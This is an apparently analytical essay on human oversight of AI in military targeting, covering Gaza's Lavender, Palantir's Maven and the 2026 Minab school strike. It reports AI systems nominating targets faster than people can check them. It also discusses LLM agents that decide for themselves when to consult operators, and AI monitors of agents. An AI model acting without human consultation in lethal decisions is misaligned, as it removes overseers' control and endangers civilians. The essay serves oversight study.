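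Bringing in machine outputs later would not have saved any of these aircraft, because the crews, like Petrov in his bunker, couldn't have seen the threat at all without a machine. The crew of the Vincennes needed a display that showed whether the aircraft was climbing, and the first Patriot battery needed a second source to check the machine's output against.

### Gaza

Israel's reported systems were used to nominate targets, a stage at which analysts faced no incoming missile and could in principle take more time. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged the system, describing it on its website in November 2023 as a tool that produces targets quickly and makes recommendations to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced about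 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day.

That increase changes the analyst's job even if every nomination is sound. In an eight-hour day, an analyst can spend 48 minutes on each of ten nominations, but less than five minutes on each of a hundred. Kochavi's figures don't include the number of analysts who shared the work, so the real time per target could have been much longer.

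The evidence about Lavender, which reportedly marks people, is of a weaker kind. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. His sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data, after a check of several hundred names found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

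At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. If a tenth were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Abraham's sources said those wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, men who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. On this account, a person did check every nomination, but confirming the listed person's sex would have caught few of these mistakes.

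The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ more about how officers used the software than about what it contained. If officers have permission to strike anyone in a database, they can use it as a target list. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could resolve much of the disagreement, but neither the army nor its critics have published any.

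Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and that it often bombed such men at home because they were easier to find there. The army replied that it assesses proportionality for each strike. If the sources are right, even a perfectly accurate list would have led to many civilian deaths, and delaying the software's output would not have prevented them.

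### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use software at several steps because targets move within minutes and jamming cuts drones off from their pilots. Delta combines reports into a shared map. GIS Arta passes a target to whichever guns are best placed to hit it. Avengers searches drone video for vehicles and weapons, and Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers finds about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, claimed in 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Karp had a commercial interest in making that claim, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

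Many attack drones also carry software for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone aimed at it after jamming breaks the link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that this raises the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate comes from the field, not a controlled trial. Here the machine takes over after a person has chosen a specific target, which is nearly the reverse of the reported practice with Lavender. However, once the link has gone, the pilot can't call off the strike if a civilian walks into view.

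No public count exists of how often Ukrainian crews hit the wrong target or reject what the software shows them. Civilians have left much of the front line, so a vehicle there is far more likely to be a military one than a farmer's flatbed truck. The Ukrainian experience is fair evidence that early outputs help an army hit more targets under time pressure, but it gives little indication of whether people would catch a mistaken target nomination in a crowded town.

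### Maven in the Iran war

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the initial intelligence and the later stages of review, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the system in a video that Palantir posted in March. Lyngaas writes that the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

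US forces reportedly also used Anthropic's Claude to flag targets, so machine outputs entered at the detection, fusion and nomination stages. The biggest reported change was in drawing up lists of proposed targets, which includes judging how well each serves the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike told Bloomberg that this work took staffs hours in past conflicts and that Maven cut much of it to several minutes.

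Officials say that humans make the final decision. "AI is not making lethal decisions", Hegseth told senators in the spring. Michael Kurilla, who commanded Centcom until 2025, said that his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using and improving it. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Staffs prepare many targets in advance and work in parallel, so this average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, but it does show how much checking would have to happen before the day of the attack. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

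### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had still not been published by early December, and its known findings come from officials who spoke anonymously. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

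Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor announced 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Earlier Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, which quoted a journalist who said that no one outside the Iranian government had confirmed them. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children were killed, which doesn't fit the later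 counts.

The sources describe the route from school to target roughly as follows.

1. US intelligence had classified the site as part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it once was. The school opened in 2016. Walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which staffs develop targets, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported.
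3. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected the database.
4. Before the war, the site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets. It emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
5. No one from the units that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed it. Hegseth had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and commanders had left the group out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory.

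No published official finding establishes that AI played a role in the strike, but officials who took part in the inquiry told Bloomberg that it found over-reliance on AI had played one. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If that is right, they made an omission error. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

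According to the officials, people had misclassified the site years earlier, so this evidence doesn't show that a model picked the school out of satellite images. "Recommended" could mean that a model ranked the site or that staff selected it with Maven's tools. Lyngaas's sources don't connect Claude to this target, and CNN wrote in May that it was not yet clear whether AI had contributed.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is the machine-as-critic design. Before Palantir added it, some of the staff had apparently been acting as though they already had such a check.

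### Was outdated intelligence the cause?

US officials have named outdated intelligence as a problem. The disaster almost certainly would not have happened without it, because the school is unlikely to have been on a list of naval targets without its old label. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door. That fits better with a target list that still counted the school as part of the base than with a missile that missed another target.

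The phrase "outdated intelligence" is misleading, because the United States had newer information. The analyst's remark was seven years old, and commercial satellite images showed the playground. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders had received warnings about out-of-date target intelligence and set them aside for "expediency". Officials told CNN that this decision led directly to the strike. If so, the commanders knew that some of their files were out of date and chose to go ahead, so verification failed as well as the data.

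Outside investigators from the UN came to a similar view. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its report said that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission concluded that US forces aimed at the building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, not that they knew children were inside. This is narrower than the claim in some coverage that the United States had intentionally targeted the school. The mission is not a court, and it did not have the Pentagon's internal records. It based its finding on 73 interviews, satellite imagery, photographs and expert advice.

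One more check might not have saved the school. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site, and several earlier reviewers had looked at the building without getting the entry changed.

### Entry point, data, time or orders

| Case | Where outputs entered | What people did | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracking an aircraft | Misread or misreported correct data | Published official inquiry |
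| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Classifying a threat | Acted on a wrong classification within about a minute | Published official inquiry |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Nominating buildings and, reportedly, people | Disputed: 20-second checks or independent examination | Anonymous officers against an official denial |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Detection, sharing and allocating targets, final guidance | Chose targets, then handed over the last part of the flight | Claims by makers, officials and analysts; no error count |
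| Minab, 2026 | Drawing up the target list | Approved a site with a wrong file | Unpublished inquiry, described by unnamed officials |

No single explanation fits these cases. At Minab the data were wrong before any software handled them. Having an analyst judge the site first might not have helped, because an analyst using the same database entry would have started with the same mistake. A confidence gate might have failed too, since a wrong entry in an official database may not have a low score. The crew of the Vincennes had good data and still shot down an airliner. If Abraham's sources are right, the orders in Gaza made the nominations deadlier than they had to be.

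The effects of time pressure are hard to separate from the effects of where machine outputs enter a decision. The speed of aircraft and missiles limited how long the Vincennes and Patriot crews had to decide. In Gaza and Iran, the armies largely set their own pace, and early outputs helped them do so by nominating more targets than staffs could have compiled by hand. An army that lets software nominate targets without adding reviewers therefore creates some of the time pressure that it later blames for mistakes. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day would have shortened the checks even without Maven, but the staff might then have had to propose fewer targets.

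Different evidence would test each explanation. To test the data explanation, investigators could give the same files to a staff working without Maven. If that staff also approved the school, the software's position in the process made little difference. To test the time explanation, they could compare how often reviewers rejected targets studied for weeks with how often they rejected those finalised in the last days before the war. They would need to account for the fact that staffs may have dealt with the easy cases first. The written orders should show whether anyone required a recent image of each target and who could waive that requirement.

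Measuring the effect of the entry point would require very good logs, or an exercise with a planted error in which only half the analysts see that the site is already a recommended target. For Minab, a useful record would show whether anyone opened the satellite images, and whether they did so before or after Maven listed the site. Approving the strike after seeing a playground in the images would be a different failure from never opening them.

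Some of this evidence probably exists. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but sources told CNN that Centcom "locked down" what they learned, even from commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran. By early July, the military had also not ordered its usual full intelligence review of the strike. One source said this review couldn't run at the same time as the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review undercut the president's claims about the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

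## Can a fixed entry point work if machines have already shaped the picture?

At Minab, the file on the school had been wrong for years before any commander approved the strike. A rule about when machine outputs may reach decision-makers does little good if their information is already wrong. Some critics go further and argue that software now shapes that information so early, and in so many places, that no later step is worth guarding.

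### Why one truck and not another

Davidovic made this case in April 2026 about agents built on large language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal. She is concerned with agents that do data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management.

Davidovic's first premise is that fusion and analysis largely explain why forces strike one target and not another. The flatbed truck fits this well, since nobody would have proposed striking it if software hadn't linked the video to the phone call. Fusion explains less about how much harm a strike does. If the colonel accepts two civilian deaths to destroy the truck, orders and priorities explain that choice. Her argument allows for this, since she counts the high-level intentions behind an operation as the other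 main factor.

The second premise is that agents take over initiative and interpretation. Conventional software prompts a person at a threshold its engineers fixed, whereas an agent determines when to do so. If its memory shows that tree shade changed the colour of a certain vehicle last time, it may proceed at a lower confidence level, or send another sensor, without consulting the operator. If a commander tells it that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, it can search every camera feed for a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, although nobody programmed that search. Even if engineers write a rule about when to consult a person, a language model interprets it.

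Agents also break orders into smaller goals and rearrange those goals as events change. Because agents draw on memory, they may respond differently to two cases that look identical to an officer. The officer then can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

Her third premise is that human judgement must, at a minimum, form part of an ordinary explanation of why something happened and part of the justification for it. A signature doesn't meet that minimum merely because the strike couldn't have gone ahead without it. So if fusion explains the strike, and an agent did the fusion, human approval at the end isn't enough.

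The second premise is based on how agents work and what armed forces say they want, not on observed use. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, but she says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. As evidence of demand, she cites a $100 million prize that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced in January for software that would turn plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles.

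Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military software may not apply to another, and parts of this criticism don't apply to every type. Palantir says that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines satellite, radar and other data, can notify users when conditions they have defined occur. The judgement staff made in choosing those conditions still helps to explain what follows. But software can remove evidence without being an agent. Primer sells a tool that, according to the company, strips music, interference and non-Russian speech from intercepted audio, then translates and summarises the rest. If a harmless local expression sounds suspicious in translation, an officer who reads only the summary can't tell that the original was harmless.

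Wood and colleagues also see less danger in early analysis than Davidovic does. They think software that nominates targets may displace human judgement about whom to strike, but software that processes intelligence need not. Yet they concede that both kinds can make the same mistakes and differ only in the significance of their output, which helps her case.

### The prosecutor and the missing alibi

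A defender of agents might say that people use judgement when they build and test the system, and that the Geneva talks already accept control exercised before use. Davidovic agrees that a person needn't act at every step, but replies that judgement can be so far from the outcome that it no longer serves its purpose, whether that is safety, responsibility or dignity. An agent that keeps revising its smaller goals may reach a result that neither its developers' nor the commander's intentions can explain.

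This reply works better for single strikes than for patterns of strikes. Suppose testers find that an agent links calls to the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of cases, and a general accepts that rate. The general's decision explains why the army hits some wrong trucks, though not why it hit a particular one. For safety, that may be enough, provided the rate stays at 2 per cent once the agent has months of memories it lacked in testing. How far is too far remains unsettled, and Davidovic calls it one of the most important questions in the debate.

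She takes monitoring more seriously, and accepts that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgement in the kill chain. She doubts that people can provide it, because an agent makes too many choices too quickly for a person to follow. Another AI system would have to monitor the agent, and the people in charge would then judge whether that second system was working rather than whether the truck carries rockets. She leaves open whether such layers could be good enough.

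But she goes too far when she also finds it hard to imagine oversight after the event without an agent. Analysts can take twenty of last week's nominations and go through the original video and recordings by hand. They would be too late to stop those strikes, but they could discover that the agent regularly drops a certain kind of report.

The Pentagon relies on a third defence, that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with a story about a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder, and that the accused has the same type of gun the killer used. He does not tell her that video supports the accused's alibi. She charges the accused, who is innocent. Anyone who later asks why will look first at what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

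The example works only if the missing evidence is decisive and the prosecutor has no reason to look for it. If she knew that this officer often left things out, her failure to ask would also be part of the explanation. A colonel whose engineers have warned that the fusion software drops contradictory reports is in the same position. When the officer's file is complete, the prosecutor's judgement matters a great deal. How often the final decision is a formality therefore depends on how often decisive evidence goes missing, which the example can't establish.

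Because the officer in the story is a person, an inquiry can ask him why he left out the alibi, and a court can punish him. If software left it out, the inquiry might find that nobody had a reason for the omission. The argument is therefore stronger against software agents than against staff officers, who have always filtered what their commanders read.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Where human judgement no longer helps cause a strike because agents have displaced it, she calls a final sign-off "little more than window-dressing". She doesn't extend this to all military AI. For instance, people can still reduce the risk that an object-recognition system on a one-way drone picks the wrong target.

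She considers a ban on agents for these tasks but thinks it unrealistic, because armed forces and companies already use them in some form. Instead she makes four proposals:

1. Governments should stop relying on human judgement as a central safeguard, especially at steps where it can't be effective.
2. Testers should develop new methods, including simulated attacks on the system, trials in real conditions, and trials of people and agents working together.
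3. Governments should require oversight mechanisms for agents, including some parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets.
4. Where human judgement remains part of the solution, policymakers should limit how far it can be from the outcome. The limit should depend on what the judgement is for and on how ordinary language and the law assign causes.

The first proposal fits poorly with the rest of the paper. She argues that agents fail a widely accepted requirement, then asks governments to rely on that requirement less. That makes sense if agents are unavoidable, but an army that hasn't yet put one in charge of fusion can still decide not to. Her argument counts against a limit that applies only at approval, but on her premises a limit at fusion would do the most good.

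### Staffs that work out of order

Even a limit set at fusion assumes that fusion happens at one time and place. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that a model of one fighter pilot facing another suits whole operations. He argues that when many people go through their own loops at different speeds, the closed loop becomes an open system of interdependent parts. The number of vulnerable points grows with the size of the system.

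In the truck example, the artillery staff might reserve a gun at 06:55 because the software has listed a possible munitions carrier. At 07:00 the officer in charge of the drones sends a second drone to the farm for the same reason. At 07:10 an analyst judges the truck without seeing the software's answer, as a human-first order requires. But other machine outputs have already shaped what the analyst sees. The analyst has the second drone's video only because the software flagged the truck, and the map on the next screen shows symbols that another program added yesterday.

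A rule tied to one step of the cycle fails because the staff work on several steps at once. A rule tied to a person and a question holds up better. For example, the person deciding whether the truck is a military objective would not be allowed to see the software's answer until they had recorded their own, while the artillery staff could carry on. The army would need to control who can open each file and label each item in it as a direct observation or a program's inference. Machines would still have shaped the analyst's picture, but the labels would show which parts to question.

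Some acts also remain separate even when the staff work untidily. Somebody adds a target to the list, an officer authorises the strike, and a crew fires. An army can set a condition for each of these acts, but a condition that requires only a click doesn't prove much. At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing on 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance argued that an approval button doesn't show that the person pressing it is in control. Oliverio covered her testimony.

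The log would record a name and a time, but not what the officer had read or whether refusing was a real option. An officer with forty nominations waiting and a commander who wants targets by noon has the power to refuse any of them, but may not feel free to do so.

### What a perfect reviewer can catch

Suppose software sends a reviewer 100 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. In 4 of the 10, something on the screen contradicts the nomination. In the other 6, the software had already filtered out the contrary evidence. The reviewer never tires, overlooks nothing and doesn't defer to the machine.

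This reviewer catches 4 of the 10 wrong nominations and approves 96 targets, including the other 6, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent. A second perfect reviewer with the same screen would not catch any of those 6, and neither would the first reviewer with an extra hour for each case. Ordinary reviewers might notice only 2 of the 4 visible errors. Training them to resist automation bias would help them catch more of those 4, but not the other 6.

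The ceiling applies if the reviewer rejects a target only when something contradicts it. An army could instead require positive proof, such as a recent image of the rockets. The reviewer would then reject some of the six, but also many of the 90 correct nominations, because rockets are often under a tarpaulin. Whether this rule is better depends on how harmful a missed target is compared with a wrong strike.

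The numbers are invented, and the real split between visible and hidden errors could be much better or worse. The Minab case suggests that hidden errors can occur without an agent, or any AI at all. If the officers who approved the target list saw only the old database entry, and not the analyst's 2019 remark, they were in the same position as the perfect reviewer.

### Getting the evidence back

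The obvious remedy is to let reviewers see what the software discarded. Suppose that in 4 of the 6 hidden cases the original material is still stored, while in the other 2 the system kept only its summary of a recording. Opening the stored material raises the most a reviewer can catch from 4 to 8. At half an hour each, reviewing the 96 nominations that survived the first review this way would take 48 hours.

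A narrower search would help, such as one for every report from the past month about the same building. Software could run the search and look for contradictions. The problem of using one system to check another would return, but in a milder form, because the reviewer reads the original report instead of the second system's verdict. If the search misses something, the reviewer is little worse off than without it, unless an empty result makes the nomination look safer than it is.

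Reviewers can't use stored data to check a place where no data was collected. The agents that Davidovic describes choose which sensors to use, so an agent may rely on the view from the road and never send a drone to look behind the barn. A useful log would record where the agent looked as well as what it found, so that a reviewer could notice the gap and ask for another pass.

In the two cases where the reviewer has only a summary, they need a source outside the system, as a staff does when facing a deceptive enemy. Another agency's recording of the call would be enough. A second program trained on the same images and fed the same video may repeat the mistake.

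People can also set limits before the software runs, so that their intent shapes the picture from the start. Davidovic's point about goals is a serious difficulty here, because an agent has to interpret that intent. If the order is to "avoid populated areas", the agent has to decide whether a farmhouse with one displaced family counts. But a few lines of ordinary code can enforce a ban on any nomination within 500 metres of the farmhouse, whatever the agent concludes. This would be one of the parts that no language model interprets, which she recommends in her third proposal. Such a limit is crude, since it would also protect a rocket launcher 400 metres away, and it covers only places that somebody remembered to list.

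### What an audit can measure

An army could audit human review afterwards to check whether it is working, a subject that Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed at the September hearing. The audit would need good records, which may not exist. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether it had used AI. Without knowing that, an inquiry cannot establish what a reviewer did with the software's output.

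Review time is the easiest thing to record. If officers spend 20 seconds on each nomination, they can't be reading the evidence, even if the rules require it. A long review is weaker evidence of careful reading, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. An officer who spends one minute on each of 90 cases and fifty minutes on each of 10 others averages almost six minutes per case, although most cases got hardly any attention. That could be sensible if the 90 were easy and analysts had already studied them for weeks. If an army sets a five-minute minimum, some officers will just wait five minutes before entering a decision.

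The rejection rate, by contrast, is attractive because it seems to show that people are prepared to say no. In the example, the perfect reviewer rejects 4 nominations in 100. A lazy reviewer who rejects every twenty-fifth nomination without reading it has the same rate, but would catch on average only 0.4 of the 10 wrong ones. The rate can fall because the software has improved or because the reviewers have stopped checking. To tell the difference, auditors would have to find out what a sample of the approved and rejected targets really were. This is difficult after a building has been destroyed, and nearly as difficult after a truck has driven away.

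Planted errors avoid that problem because the auditors know the right answer. They might label an ambulance as a munitions carrier, leave its markings visible in the video, and see who notices. If a team catches 16 of 20 such errors, it scores 80 per cent, though with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Reviewers who know a test is under way will probably look harder than usual. They may also get used to finding an error in every fifth file, and do worse when only one file in five hundred contains a real error.

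Where the auditors plant the error also matters. If the contradiction is on the screen, the perfect reviewer scores 100 per cent and still approves six wrong targets a day, assuming 100 daily nominations. To test the filtering, auditors would have to put the contradiction into the raw data, for example as a hospital's radio message that gives the ambulance's number plate, and check whether it reaches anyone. If it doesn't, they should be able to use the log to find where it disappeared.

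Auditors should run a test like this in an exercise, because a planted target in a live system could lead to a real strike. If the agent has a memory, they should also use a separate copy. Otherwise the agent might remember the planted messages and draw on them when a real ambulance appears.

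## Does waiting for human judgement cost too much in war?

Going back to the original recordings, asking a second reviewer and sending another drone all take time, and an enemy can use that time to shoot. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 27 kilometres away, flying low at 900 metres a second, so the crew has 30 seconds before it hits. If eight such missiles arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes 50 seconds too late. A swarm of cheap drones could overwhelm the operator in the same way.

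Delay can also kill soldiers on land. A rocket launcher that fires on friendly troops and drives off five minutes later will escape any strike that waits for a ten-minute review. If the enemy lets software fire without human approval, an army that waits for approval may always be reacting to attacks. US targeting doctrine similarly says that adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. According to The Straits Times, the doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

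Some commanders say that software is already protecting their own forces. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury, AFSOC chief says*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, made this claim about the war against Iran. This is a commander's testimony rather than a measurement, but anyone who wants to restrict such tools has to consider the aircrews as well as the people on the ground.

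### Twenty people or two thousand

The best-known figure for the labour that software saves comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's targeting cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Later accounts shorten this to 20 people doing the work of 2,000.

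Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The corps achieved its result in exercises that end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The two headcounts may also cover different jobs, because the 20 are the people in the cell, but the 2,000 seem to include everyone whose work supported it.

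The comparison doesn't include how many wrong targets either cell chose. Probasco wrote about how the Army developed Maven and deliberately left out operational details. In one set of tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. It has probably improved since then. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the improvement as dramatic and maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but gives no error rate.

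The wartime figures also measure output, and a count of targets struck would include a school as well as a barracks. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what it says was possible before. GZERO Media (2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven, as saying that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. She also warns that people's ability to cross-check is eroding.

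Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, gives a better reason to welcome the software. He said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software halved collection time, the same analyst would have about four hours for analysis. Commanders could use those hours to judge each target more carefully or to nominate more targets.

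### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software on the same problems in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, four company teams and one in-house team wrote software with American and Canadian battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the task as working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. An official said the tools cut average decision time to a seventh and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. He described the machines' errors as "on par with human error".

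In the second experiment, people and software matched weapons to identified targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. It also reports that 70 per cent of recommendations were valid in one case, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

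The 400-fold figure leaves out the time it takes to check the plans. If an officer needs two minutes per plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three of their own. Checking only three takes about six minutes, which is two to three times faster than having people write them, assuming the plans people wrote need no separate check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No officer will read 300 plans, so software would have to choose which ones the officer sees.

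In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given participants unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages to read beforehand and very little time. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. These conditions aren't unfair, since a real war could surprise planners in the same way. But the company behind the best tool had first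 standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A staff facing a surprise attack might not have time for this preparation.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The Air Force organised the tests and published the results itself. Its accounts of the second and third experiments don't include how often people caught the machines' invalid plans or how serious those plans were. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, July 2026) reported faster decisions again in a follow-up called MASH, though the Air Force was still analysing the data.

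### When the person makes the result worse

Waiting for a person could also reduce accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

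On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). People usually made the final decision, as they would in most proposals for military use.

In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with AI 90 per cent. If people who disagreed with the AI about a bird had been equally likely to switch to its answer whether their own was right or wrong,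 they would have scored between 73 and 81 per cent. They must therefore have known, to some extent, which answers to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Again, people with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. The automated method can also make mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

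These findings count against having an officer recheck everything that software already does better. If software is better than analysts at telling a truck from a trailer, the analysts may be more useful finding out who is in the farmhouse. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better, though this doesn't prove that dividing it was the cause. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

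The better of the two is also a demanding standard, because an experimenter learns from the results whether people or the AI did better, while a commander has to know before the strike. An enemy who changes tactics can make last month's test misleading. The experiments also covered many different tasks and participants, including doctors, students and online workers, so their average can't predict how a targeting staff would perform. An accuracy score also leaves out the legal duties of the people who decide.

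### How many reviewers would an army need?

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes takes about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing each one for an hour takes 125 people. If the software nominates 5,000 a day, the reviews take 105 people at ten minutes each and 625 at an hour each. Having two people judge each case independently would double these numbers.

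According to Probasco, Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If each decision took one reviewer ten minutes, that would require 167 reviewers working at once, or about 500 to cover a full day in three shifts.

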